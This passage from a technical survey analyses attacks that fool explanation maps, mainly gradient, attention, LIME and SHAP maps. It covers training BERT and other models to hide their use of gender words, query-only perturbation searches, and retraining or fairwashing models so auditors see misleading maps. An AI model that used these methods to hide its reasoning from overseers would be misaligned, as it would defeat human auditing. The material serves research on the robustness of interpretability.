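They tested this on several models, including BERT, a transformer for text. One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, using data they had filtered to make gender a useful clue. In the ordinary BERT, the head that attended most to gender words gave them 99.7% of its attention. The penalty reduced that share to below 0.001%, while accuracy fell from 97.2% to 97.1%. A BERT given no gender words reached 95.0%, so the penalised model was evidently still using them.

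A second task shows this more clearly, because its labels depended only on the pronouns in a biography. With the pronouns removed, BERT got 72.8% right. The penalised model got 99.9% right, again with less than 0.001% of any head's attention on the pronouns. For these tests, Pruthi and colleagues also restricted BERT so that the hidden words and the other words could not attend to each other, which blocked one obvious way for the model to use the hidden words indirectly, through the other words.

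Smaller models got around the penalty in other ways. The BiLSTM copied information about the pronouns into the vectors of neighbouring words. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training. A simpler model with no connections between words made the vectors of the hidden words longer. A word with a thousandth of the attention contributes as much as before if its vector is a thousand times as long.

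The deception did not always work. In a sentiment task, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review itself. The simple model's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, about the level of guessing, while BERT's stayed above 90%. The researchers suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to classify the reviews accurately while paying little attention to them.

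They also showed three graduate students attention maps from BiLSTMs, with 50 biographies for each version of the model. With ordinary attention, the students said gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the penalised model, the students said this of none, and rated its maps almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). They also saw no influence of gender in a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, but gave its maps the lowest possible rating, 1.00, because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. Three students are a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly. The results suggest that people will trust a map more if an attacker removes attention only from the incriminating words than if the attacker changes the map as much as possible.

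Changing attention maps in these ways requires control over training, as do the attacks that retrain a network to alter its gradient maps. A job applicant who can edit only their own biography doesn't have that control.

### Changing only the input

With full access, an attacker could reuse the loss that Dombrowski and colleagues minimised for gradient maps and put an attention map in its place:

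$$\lVert R(x+\delta) - R_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $R$ is the class token's row of the rollout matrix. Rollout is a product of averaged softmax outputs, so one ordinary backward pass gives the gradient of the whole loss with respect to the image.

Rollout is likely to be harder to change than a single head's attention. In a layer with 12 heads, moving all of one head's attention from one patch to another shifts the average by 1/12. Rollout then averages the result with the identity matrix, which halves the shift to 1/24, or about 0.04. The attacker has to alter many heads, probably in several layers, to change the map substantially.

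Several experiments move attention by changing the input, but they are designed to cause a wrong prediction. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that an adversarial patch, a small area of the image altered to cause a mistake, draws the rollout attention of the vision transformer DeiT. DeiT's gradient map also concentrates on the patch, while similar patches hardly affect the gradient map of ResNet, a convolutional network. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) reports that when ordinary corruption such as noise spoiled a few patches, the transformer's attention avoided them and the prediction stayed correct, but adversarial patches drew the attention and the prediction was wrong.

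The attack in *Patch-Fool* (2022) goes after attention deliberately:

1. Add up the attention that each patch receives from all tokens and heads in an early layer, by default layer 5, and select a patch by this measure. Later layers are less suitable because their tokens already mix information from many patches.
2. Change the selected patch to increase both the classification error and the attention that other patches pay to it.
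3. Where the gradients of these two aims conflict, adjust them before taking the step.

The third step indicates that moving attention and changing the prediction are partly separate aims. If the attacker rewarded the original prediction in step 2 instead of penalising it, the same procedure would become an attack on the attention map. The patch experiments didn't test that version, so they don't meet the condition that the prediction stays the same. They may also fail the condition that the image looks the same, because patch attacks often allow large changes inside the patch.

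X-Shift, the attack by Babadi and Karimipour, is designed to keep the prediction, but it changes maps of how well each patch matches a text, not attention weights. Together, these experiments make it look feasible for an attacker with full access to change a rollout map while keeping the label. They don't measure how far the map could move within a given limit on the change to each pixel.

Some attackers might also want to do the reverse and change the prediction while keeping the attention steady. *ViTGuard* (2024) describes a detector that reconstructs each image, compares the class token's rollout attention before and after reconstruction, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold. An attacker who kept the attention steady might avoid detection.

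### Steady under noise

Attention rollout looks unusually stable in recent measurements. *AtomEx* (2026) made small changes to 43 photographs for a beagle-recognition task, none of the changes altering the model's decision, and reports how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after. The measure is intersection over union, so 1 means the region did not move. LeGrad, in the table, builds its map from gradients with respect to the attention weights.

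| Change to the image | Attention rollout | LeGrad | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Noise, level 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Brightness cut to 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

For regions of equal size, 0.83 means that about 91% of the highlighted pixels stayed highlighted, and 0.39 means about 56%. Rollout did less well when the photographs became slightly darker, and its highlighted regions changed more than those of LeGrad or Grad-CAM.

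Nishankar and colleagues found a larger gap on ViT-B/16. They made three small random changes to each of 1,000 images and recorded the largest relative change in the map. This averaged 0.090 for rollout, 1.110 for integrated gradients and 2.692 for the simple gradient. But they describe the rollout maps as nearly flat. Their highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with about 61% for a random pixel.

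Flatness probably explains part of this result, since a map that gave every patch the same score would be stable but useless. Flatness doesn't easily explain the beagle photographs, because even tiny changes to a nearly flat map should change which pixels rank highest. Averaging over heads and layers may also make the maps more stable. Rollout may also give high scores to similar places whatever the picture shows, which an evaluator could check by comparing the maps of unrelated images.

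Whether the steady map is also a good one depends on the test. Jia and colleagues removed pixels from images of semiconductor wafers in order of their scores on the map and tracked the model's confidence. A small vision transformer with rollout got 0.211 (lower is better), while three other networks with Grad-CAM got between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ranking of the networks reversed.

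None of these measurements involves an attacker. To a first approximation, an input change $\delta$ alters an attention logit $s$ by $\nabla s \cdot \delta$, so, as with gradient maps, a deliberately chosen change can alter the logit much more than noise of the same size. The contrast between corrupted and adversarial patches also suggests this. A rollout map that changes little under noise may therefore still change a lot under attack.

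### A map without a class

Rollout involves no class score, which Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, confirmed on four sizes of vision transformer. They compared the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up, and rollout's class sensitivity was 0.000 every time. (Their printed formula, $1 - \rho/2$, would give 0.5 for two identical maps. The reported scores fit $(1-\rho)/2$.)

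A rollout map can therefore be misleading as evidence for one diagnosis over another even without an attack. It is also less closely linked to the prediction than integrated-gradients scores, which by completeness must sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Altering only a transformer's final classification layer could change every prediction while leaving every rollout map the same.

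Some methods make an attention map specific to a class by multiplying the attention weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to them. An attacker then needs second derivatives, as for gradient maps. The gradient can also make the map less stable. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) reports tests on photographs of Mexican buildings in which rollout had an instability score of 2.34 and a gradient-weighted version had 3.79. Adding gradients to the paper's own filtered version of rollout raised its score from 1.76 to 3.59. LeGrad's results on the beagle photographs show that gradients don't always make the map less stable.

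In language models, the output can also change while the attention hardly does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model told not to use a certain word. At the point where the model either used or avoided the word, its attention to the word in the instruction averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. These averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that differ, and the experiment doesn't measure stability or resistance to attack. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal rather than a direct sign of what information the model uses.

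### Attackers with only queries

If a service returns an attention map with each prediction, an attacker could use the same trial-and-error search on it as on any other map. The researchers who built the three model-agnostic attacks on individual inputs did not test them on attention maps, so their results may not carry over. The search might well be slower against rollout, because it starts from random changes, and a map that hardly responds to those gives the attacker little information to guide the search.

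When a service returns only scores, the attacker needs a substitute model whose attention resembles the hidden model's. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models only to copy another model's outputs, the copies' attention was also close to the original's, with an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.10 across four tasks. But the copies were small text models that shared the original's design and training texts, which an outsider may not have. And if the owner has trained the hidden model to disguise its attention, a substitute could match its scores closely and still have a very different attention map.

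## Changing maps with only the model's outputs

An attacker without the weights has to replace backpropagation with queries, and the simplest method takes a very large number of them. If a service returns an explanation map with every prediction, the attacker can use each map to compute a loss that falls as the map approaches the target. To learn how the loss depends on one input value, the attacker raises that value slightly and queries again.

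For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, one gradient takes 150,529 queries, one for each input value and one for the unchanged image. The 300 steps that Ghorbani and colleagues used with full access would take about 45 million queries, or about 17 months at one query a second.

### Sampling random directions

Changing all the values at once is much cheaper. The attacker can use the noise formula from earlier, with the loss in place of the model's output:

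$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(x) \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon_k) - \mathcal{L}(x)\big)\,\epsilon_k$$

As before, $\epsilon_k$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $n$ is the number of samples. Subtracting $\mathcal{L}(x)$ leaves the expected result unchanged but removes a lot of random error.

With few samples, the estimate is poor. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of input values. For the large colour image, the cosine is 0.026 with 100 samples, about ten times what a single random direction typically gives, and 0.50 with 50,000 samples. An attacker can still make progress with a poor estimate, because many small steps that each go slightly downhill add up, while their random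 errors partly cancel.

Sampling also avoids the problem of ReLU's zero second derivative. In the two-input max model, suppose the attacker starts at (1.00, 0.99), wants the map (0, 1) and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 24% of the samples land where $x_2$ is larger, and there the squared distance to the target drops from 2 to 0. The average loss over the samples therefore changes smoothly as the attacker moves the centre, with a slope of 44 in $x_1$ and −44 in $x_2$, so the estimated gradient correctly shows that lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ reduces the loss. Because the noise smooths the loss, the attacker doesn't need to replace ReLU with softplus, as they did with full access.

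### A targeted search with 50,000 queries

AttaXAI, the attack by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, applies this idea to copying a chosen map. In each round it queries the service with $\lambda$ random variations $z_k$ of the current image $\hat{x}$ and then updates the image:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} - \frac{\eta}{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\, \frac{z_k - \hat{x}}{\sigma^2}$$

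Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ covers both the map and the model's outputs. The attack adjusts $\sigma$, the size of the random changes, in a similar way. The published pseudocode has a plus sign instead of the minus, which would raise the loss. This is probably a typo, since the reported losses fall.

For each combination of network and dataset, Vitrack Tamam and her co-authors drew 100 random pairs of images. In each pair, they used one image's map as the target and altered the other image. They allowed up to 50,000 queries, which would take about 14 hours at one query a second. The next table gives their averages for VGG-16 on ImageNet.

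| Queries | Error in the map | Change in the image | Change in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.010 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.017 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30,000 | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.022 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.027 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50,000 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.033 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

There is good evidence that the attack preserved the model's predictions, since the outputs hardly changed and every altered image kept its label. The evidence for the other two conditions of an attack is weaker.

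Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the error in the map fell by about a third while the change in the image more than tripled. In many runs the map stopped improving after about 25,000 queries. The loss has no term for the size of the image change, and the procedure sets no limit on it, so the later queries mostly added distortion.

That distortion may also be visible, but the table doesn't give the scale of the pixel values. If the figures are mean squared errors on pixel values from 0 to 1, then 0.033 corresponds to a typical change of 0.18, or 46 levels out of 255, which a viewer would easily notice. If the pixel values are in the rescaled units that these networks usually take as input, the typical change is about 10 levels.

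The table also leaves out the error before the attack and the error after random noise, so a reader can't tell how far the maps moved towards their targets. The final error looks tiny only because each pixel's score is tiny. If each map adds up to one, the average score in an image of this size is 0.00002, which is less than the typical error of 0.00003 after 50,000 queries. The maps could still match their targets closely if a few pixels hold most of the total, and the example pictures do look convincing, but the average errors alone don't show a close match. Vitrack Tamam and her co-authors found that a smaller distance doesn't always make an attack more convincing.

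The write-up has two other discrepancies. The text gives the final error for VGG-16 on ImageNet as about $10^{-10}$, an eighth of the value in the table. For Inception-v3, the listed change in the image is 0.027 at 40,000 queries and 0.00000033 at 50,000, but the second figure is almost certainly a misprint for 0.033.

Of the five kinds of map they tested, the simple gradient ended up closest to its target on every network. They call guided backpropagation the most robust, but on Inception-v3 it was about as easy to change as the simple gradient. These rankings by final error are unreliable because maps from different methods may start at different distances from their targets.

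The tests of AttaXAI left out integrated gradients, which it could attack without alteration. But 50,000 queries may not be enough to change these maps, because they held up well against the full-access attack of Ghorbani and colleagues.

### What a returned map gives the attacker

A service runs backpropagation for each gradient map it returns to the attacker. For integrated gradients with 100 points on the path, the service would compute five million gradients to answer 50,000 queries. The attacker pays only what the service charges per query.

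*Almost for Free* (2026) notes that, under certain conditions, an explanation is the same gradient that full-access attacks on predictions start from. Studies of model theft give some idea of how much this gradient helps an attacker. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that trained a copy of an image classifier to 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries that returned gradients. A similar attack that used only predictions took 20 million queries.

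An attacker who wants to change a map could save far more than AttaXAI does. Suppose the service returns the complete gradient, with signs, so that $h(x) = \nabla F(x)$. Let $v = h(x) - h_{\text{target}}$ be the difference between the current map and the target. The gradient of the squared distance $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is $2Hv$, where $H$ is the table of second derivatives. Two maps are enough to estimate it:

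$$2Hv \approx \frac{2}{t}\big(h(x + tv) - h(x)\big)$$

So each step takes two queries regardless of image size, and 300 steps take 600. The attacker can also use the returned gradient to see which changes would move the class score and avoid them. On a ReLU network, $t$ has to be large enough for the second query to cross some kinks.

This shortcut fails if the service returns only a picture of the map, without the signs. AttaXAI doesn't need the signs, so it applies more widely. But its budget of 50,000 queries doesn't indicate the minimum an attacker needs when a service returns more information.

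### One change without a search

An attacker who only wants the map to be different may be able to skip the search. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, propose an attack, eXIAA, that alters the image once:

1. Query the original image and note the second-likeliest class, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. From a collection of cat pictures, choose the one that the model classifies most confidently.
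3. Get the explanation map for that picture and select a share of its positive scores, starting with the highest. This share is the setting top-$k$.
4. At those positions only, blend the cat picture into the original: $\hat{x}_i = (1 - \alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$.

With $\alpha = 0.09$, a pixel value of 200 blended with a value of 100 becomes 191. The largest possible change is 23 levels out of 255, compared with 8 in the example from Ghorbani and colleagues. The blending is meant to add features that the model associates with the rival class and so shift the explanation towards them. In a test on CIFAR-10, pictures from the second most likely class worked at least as well as pictures from any other class.

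The attacker needs the model's predictions and the map of the cat picture, but doesn't use the map of the original picture. The attacker therefore can't aim for a particular map, and needs another query to find out whether the attack worked.

Pesce and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the maps before and after the attack, then divide by the total of the original map. The five-pixel map from earlier changes by 60% on this measure. It also includes changes in overall strength, so doubling every score would count as a 100% change even though the pattern stayed the same.

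The eXIAA paper compares its attack with Gaussian noise on two networks, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the results for $\alpha = 0.09$ and top-$k$ = 0.1, with the average shift in the model's confidence in brackets. The last column shows the results for stronger noise, at the level that shifted the confidence about as much as eXIAA did.

| Map and network | eXIAA | Noise, same settings | Noise, similar shift in confidence |
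|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, ResNet-18 | 68.3% (3.9 points) | 59.6% (1.5) | 74.9% (3.9) |
| Simple gradient, ViT-B/16 | 93.4% (2.9) | 52.4% (0.8) | 91.2% (2.7) |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-18 | 69.2% (3.7) | 65.0% (1.5) | 88.8% (3.7) |
| Integrated gradients, ViT-B/16 | 79.1% (4.2) | 35.6% (0.8) | no such setting |

At the same settings, eXIAA changes the maps much more than noise does on the transformer, but only slightly more on ResNet-18. When eXIAA blends in 1% of the positive features, it changes ResNet-18's integrated-gradients map by 28.1%, while noise changes it by 31.1%. At 5%, the two changes are about equal.

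At equal settings, however, noise changed the images less than eXIAA did, as measured by SSIM, and also moved the prediction less. When the two are compared at similar shifts in confidence, most of eXIAA's advantage disappears, and in several cases noise changes the map more. For integrated gradients on ViT-B/16, no noise setting shifted the confidence by 4 points, but at a shift of about 2 points, noise changed the map by 73.8% and eXIAA changed it by 48.4%.

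This second comparison isn't decisive either, because the stronger noise may be easier to see. A fair test would make the noise and the attack equally visible. The experiments are good evidence that explanation maps are unstable, but without that test they are weak evidence that choosing the pixels cleverly adds much. Pesce and colleagues also report the average shift in confidence rather than how many images kept their label.

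### Searching for the largest change

Huang and colleagues compare their genetic search with a much better noise baseline. The search keeps a population of 1,000 altered images for 500 rounds, so each attack computes about 500,000 maps. The baseline gets the same number of tries, drawing 500,000 random changes within the same limit and keeping the best. The table gives the largest mean squared error between maps that each method found, averaged over 100 images.

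| Images | Genetic search | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.549 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 42.436 | 0.589 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.204 | 0.013 |

The search found changes about 6, 70 and 250 times as large. Some of this difference could come from stronger gradients rather than a different pattern, because the error depends on the map's scale. Huang and his co-authors therefore used the Pearson correlation in most of their other tests, and treated a correlation below 0.4 as a sign of an inconsistent explanation.

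The search also succeeded against integrated gradients by that standard. On 20 ImageNet photographs and a large ResNet, the lowest correlation it found with the original map averaged 0.191, compared with 0.159 for gradients multiplied by the input. On four CIFAR-10 networks, the averages for integrated gradients were between 0.04 and 0.12. Integrated gradients held up best of the four methods on each of those networks, but even a correlation of 0.12 is too low to call the map stable.

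Huang and colleagues also estimated how often random changes alone push the correlation below 0.4. Because this is very rare for some maps, they don't simply count. They lower the correlation threshold in stages, so that about a tenth of the samples pass each one, and draw new samples near those that passed. The product of the pass rates is the overall probability:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_m$$

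For example, seventeen stages, each with a pass rate of one in ten, give a probability of $10^{-17}$, which is roughly their estimate for integrated gradients on the ImageNet photographs. For gradients multiplied by the input, the estimate is about 1 in 100. They checked the technique against ordinary sampling with 100 million samples, which can't measure probabilities anywhere near $10^{-17}$, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But the estimates for the two methods differ by about 15 orders of magnitude. In a test with random noise, the integrated-gradients maps would have looked almost perfectly stable, even though a search that used only outputs and maps could change them drastically.

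An attacker probably needs less than the full budget. In tests of the settings, the search had mostly converged after 300 rounds, and populations above 500 brought little improvement, so around 150,000 maps might be enough. The limit on the change in the MNIST results is unclear, because the paper's text gives it as 0.3 and the appendix as 0.1.

Against LIME and SHAP, the search drove the correlation below 0.002 in every setting tested. Much of the weakness came from a step outside the model. Both tools first divide the image into regions to hide, about 40 in these tests, and small changes to the pixels moved the boundaries between regions. When the researchers kept the regions fixed, the lowest correlation for LIME rose to 0.36 on MNIST and 0.35 on CelebA, but stayed near zero on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows which software divides the image could move the boundaries without querying the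 model.

On MNIST, random changes pushed LIME's correlation below 0.4 about 69% of the time with 200 samples per map, so a planned attack's success there means little. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, random changes did so about 2% of the time.

### Swapping words

An attacker has fewer options to search through in text. For a 20-word sentence, the word-swapping attack by Sinha and colleagues needs 20 queries to rank the words. It then changes at most half of them, trying up to 50 replacements for each, which adds no more than 500 queries. If the service returns the map each time, the whole attack takes up to about 520 queries.

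Sinha and colleagues compared the word swaps that changed the map most with swaps chosen at random from the same acceptable candidates. The table shows the average rank correlation between the original and new maps for film-review sentences in which they changed under 10% of the words.

| Map and model | Chosen swaps | Random swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 |
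| Integrated gradients, RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| LIME, DistilBERT | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| LIME, RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The paper's headline result is a drop of more than 20% in rank correlation, but random swaps alone lowered the correlation from 1 to about 0.8. Choosing the swaps carefully lowered it by a further 0.15 to 0.17. The choice made less difference for integrated gradients on DistilBERT with news articles, where the correlation was 0.81 after chosen swaps and 0.86 after random ones. The set of most important words also changed less than the full ranking. For integrated gradients on the film reviews, 77% of the top half of the words stayed in the top half after chosen swaps and 81% after random ones.

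The altered sentences don't always read like the originals. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stays negative, but the model's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57, and the new sentence wrongly has "a" before "occasionally". Across the film reviews, average perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 131 to 287 for the swaps chosen on DistilBERT. A reader comparing the two versions would notice the difference, but someone who saw only the altered sentence might not.

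### Scores without maps

If the service returns scores but no maps, the attacker has to reconstruct every map used in the search. The next table shows the total queries for each search, calculated as the number of maps times the queries needed to build one. The totals are based on 500 queries for a LIME map, the number Sinha and colleagues used, and 5,000 for a rough integrated-gradients map, as in Cai and Wunder's tests of GEEX.

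| Search | With returned maps | With scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps against LIME, 20-word sentence | 520 | about 250,000 |
| Genetic search against LIME | 500,000 | 250 million |
| AttaXAI's budget, against integrated gradients | 50,000 | 250 million |

At one query a second, 250,000 queries take about three days, which a determined attacker might manage. 250 million queries would take about eight years, which is impractical against most services unless the attacker can send many queries at once.

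LIME and SHAP suit this attacker best, but they are slow to compute even with a copy of the model. When Huang and colleagues timed their search on face images, a round of 1,000 integrated-gradients maps took 0.28 seconds on one graphics processor, and a round of LIME maps took 740 seconds. All 500 rounds would take a little over two minutes with integrated gradients and more than four days with LIME.

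For simple gradients, the attacker could combine the two-map shortcut with gradients estimated one value at a time. Each step would take two gradients, or about 301,000 queries, so 300 steps would take about 90 million. Rounding is another obstacle, because the attacker divides by a small step twice, which magnifies the rounding error each time. With a step of 0.01 and scores rounded to four decimal places, the error can reach 0.01 in a derivative and 2 in a second derivative.

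Integrated gradients are even harder to estimate for text. The path runs through the embeddings, from a reference such as a padding token to the real words, and the points in between don't correspond to any text. If a service accepts only text, the attacker can't query those points and so can't use the estimate that works for images.

Some techniques from attacks on predictions could reduce the number of queries. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco et al. (2025) train a substitute model on the same task, compute its Grad-CAM map and estimate the remote model's gradient only in the areas the map highlights. If those areas cover a tenth of the image, one gradient takes about 15,000 queries instead of 150,529. They also estimate the gradient at scattered points and blur the result to fill the gaps. Sampling one pixel in 16 this way would take about 9,400 queries for the whole image.

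Both savings may be smaller for an attack on a map. The pixels that affect the prediction most may not be the ones that change the map most. The blurring assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, but the sharp variation that makes gradient maps easy to attack makes that less likely.

An attacker can guess part of a map without using any model. *Almost for Free* points out that explanation maps overlap considerably with the edges in an image, which simple filters can find. This overlap may help an attacker predict where the high scores are, but it doesn't show which change to the image would move them.

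Using a substitute model is therefore the most practical way to produce a chosen map. The attacker would prepare the image with full access to the substitute, then send it to the real service once or twice to check that the prediction is unchanged. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues suggest this kind of transfer to avoid needing feedback from the model. The attacker could not check the map from the service's scores and would have to assume that it had changed as it did on the substitute.

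## When the attacker controls the model

An attacker who builds or retrains the model can change its maps for every input without changing the inputs. A bank could do this to make a regulator believe its loan decisions ignore gender, much as the hiring company trained its model to hide attention to gendered words.

Attackers who control the model have full access to it from the start, but their techniques can still be model-specific or model-agnostic. Baniecki and Biecek give an example of each. The model-specific attack, from *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019), retrains a neural network by gradient descent, so it requires adjustable weights and usable gradients. The model-agnostic attack, from *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), works with any kind of model because LIME and SHAP query the model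 with unnatural inputs, on which it may behave differently.

The condition that the prediction stays the same also needs restating when the attacker can change the model. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish an altered model that is about as accurate as the original from one that makes the same predictions, including the same mistakes. Two models that are each 90% accurate can still disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

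### Adding the map to the training loss

Heo and his co-authors start with a trained network and continue training it on a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

The first part is the usual classification loss, which keeps the network accurate. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, falls as the maps approach what the attacker wants.

ReLU's zero second derivative is less of an obstacle when the attacker can change the weights than in attacks on the input. While the unit is on, the gradient of $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with respect to $x$ is $vw$, which changes with $w$ but not with small changes in $x$. The attacker can therefore train the weights without replacing ReLU with softplus.

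The researchers tried three ways of making the maps uninformative: moving the high scores to the frame of the picture, lowering the scores of the pixels that ranked highest on the original network, and moving the centre of the map. They set a threshold for each; the centre, for example, had to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. The table shows how many of 10,000 ImageNet photographs met the threshold, and the range of accuracy across the three altered networks.

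| Map and network | Frame | Top pixels | Centre | Accuracy after (before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG19 | 89.2% | 96.0% | 81.0% | 70.6–72.1% (72.4%) |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 67.3% | 74.2–74.7% (76.1%) |
| Grad-CAM, DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 98.3% | 72.7% | 72.4–73.7% (74.4%) |
| LRP, VGG19 | 87.5% | 96.3% | 99.9% | 70.4–71.8% (72.4%) |
| LRP, ResNet50 | 83.2% | 61.5% | 63.3% | 73.0–73.7% (76.1%) |
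| LRP, DenseNet121 | 26.6% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 72.3–72.8% (74.4%) |

Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. The photographs were not in the training data, so an attacker doesn't need to know which images a reviewer will pick.

Simple gradient maps often changed too, although these networks had been trained only against LRP or Grad-CAM. Heo and colleagues took the gradient at a late layer here, not at the pixels. After training against LRP, between 10% and 88% of the simple gradient maps met the thresholds. After training against Grad-CAM, under 1% did on VGG19 and ResNet50, but 92% did in the frame test on DenseNet121. Checking a second explanation method therefore protects a reviewer in some cases but not in others.

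A harder manipulation swaps the explanations of two classes. In 200 composite pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, the attack aimed to make the map for "elephant" highlight the fire engine and vice versa. It succeeded about 95% of the time for LRP on VGG19, but at most 4% of the time on DenseNet121 with either method.

The retraining might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps would be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this on DenseNet121 by altering pixels in the order of their Grad-CAM scores and measuring how the prediction changed. The original network's maps were about as good a guide to the retrained network as to the original one, while the retrained network's own maps did worse than a random order. The retrained network evidently still relied on much the same parts of the image as before.

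They also tried SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image. The network lost around 10% of its top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five highest-ranked predictions) before those maps looked convincingly altered. They concluded that methods that combine gradients from several points are much harder to manipulate, but they didn't test integrated gradients.

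### What real data leave undetermined

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that an attacker can in principle change a model's explanations without reducing its accuracy. They start from the fact that real inputs occupy a very thin region of all possible inputs. For example, nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Real data fix the model's outputs inside this region, and so how fast the output changes between neighbouring real inputs. They don't fix how the output changes in directions that lead out of the region, and a gradient map includes those directions too.

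For any classifier and any target map, the theorem guarantees that another classifier exists with the same outputs on all real data and a gradient map close to the target. If the region has $d$ dimensions, the input has $D$ values and the scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the map and the target is at most $d/D$. For 784-pixel pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues approximated the region with 30 dimensions, which gives a limit of 0.04. That still allows a typical error of 0.2 per pixel, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a perfect copy. It also doesn't guarantee that a network of a particular design can represent the second classifier.

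None of this conflicts with implementation invariance, because the two classifiers in the theorem agree only on real inputs.

Their loan example shows this freedom. A bank scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It then adds the applicant's tax as a third input. Tax is always 40% of income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times that expression to the score without changing any decision. The next table shows the maps for a man with an income of 0.5 on the bank's scale, with all zeros as the reference input.

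| Map | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Simple gradient, altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, original model | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, altered model | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 |

Gender now looks negligible, although it matters exactly as much as before. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the change, because the integrated-gradients scores add up to 0.95 for both models. A careful reviewer might question two huge scores that almost cancel, but in an image the attacker can spread the same manipulation over thousands of pixels, which makes it harder to notice.

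Anders and colleagues trained networks to reproduce an original image classifier's outputs while showing the number 42 on every explanation map. The maps reached an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points on handwritten digits and clothing. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, a larger loss than the 0.2% given in the paper's text. The theorem covers simple gradients, gradients multiplied by the input and one version of LRP, but the experiments also succeeded against integrated gradients, where the manipulated network had 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The path averaging in integrated gradients gave much less protection than the SmoothGrad result had suggested, at least on small images.

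The researchers propose removing the undetermined part of the map and keeping only the directions that stay within the data. In the loan example, this gives about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, so gender is prominent again. Maps projected this way also moved much less when the researchers trained networks specifically to alter them. However, finding the region where the data lie is difficult and requires plenty of real data. On CIFAR-10, estimating it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the researchers describe doing so for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

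### Querying with realistic inputs

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use could never occur in practice. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) give the example of a model that uses a house's size and price. To measure how much price matters, SHAP may keep the size of a large house and substitute the price of a small one.

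Some researchers propose drawing the altered inputs from a generator that has learned from real data which values go together, for example that large houses mostly have high prices. To test this, they built models that depended only on a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, and were designed to hide it. They gave the simulated attackers the same generators, then counted how often the explanation still ranked the sensitive feature first.

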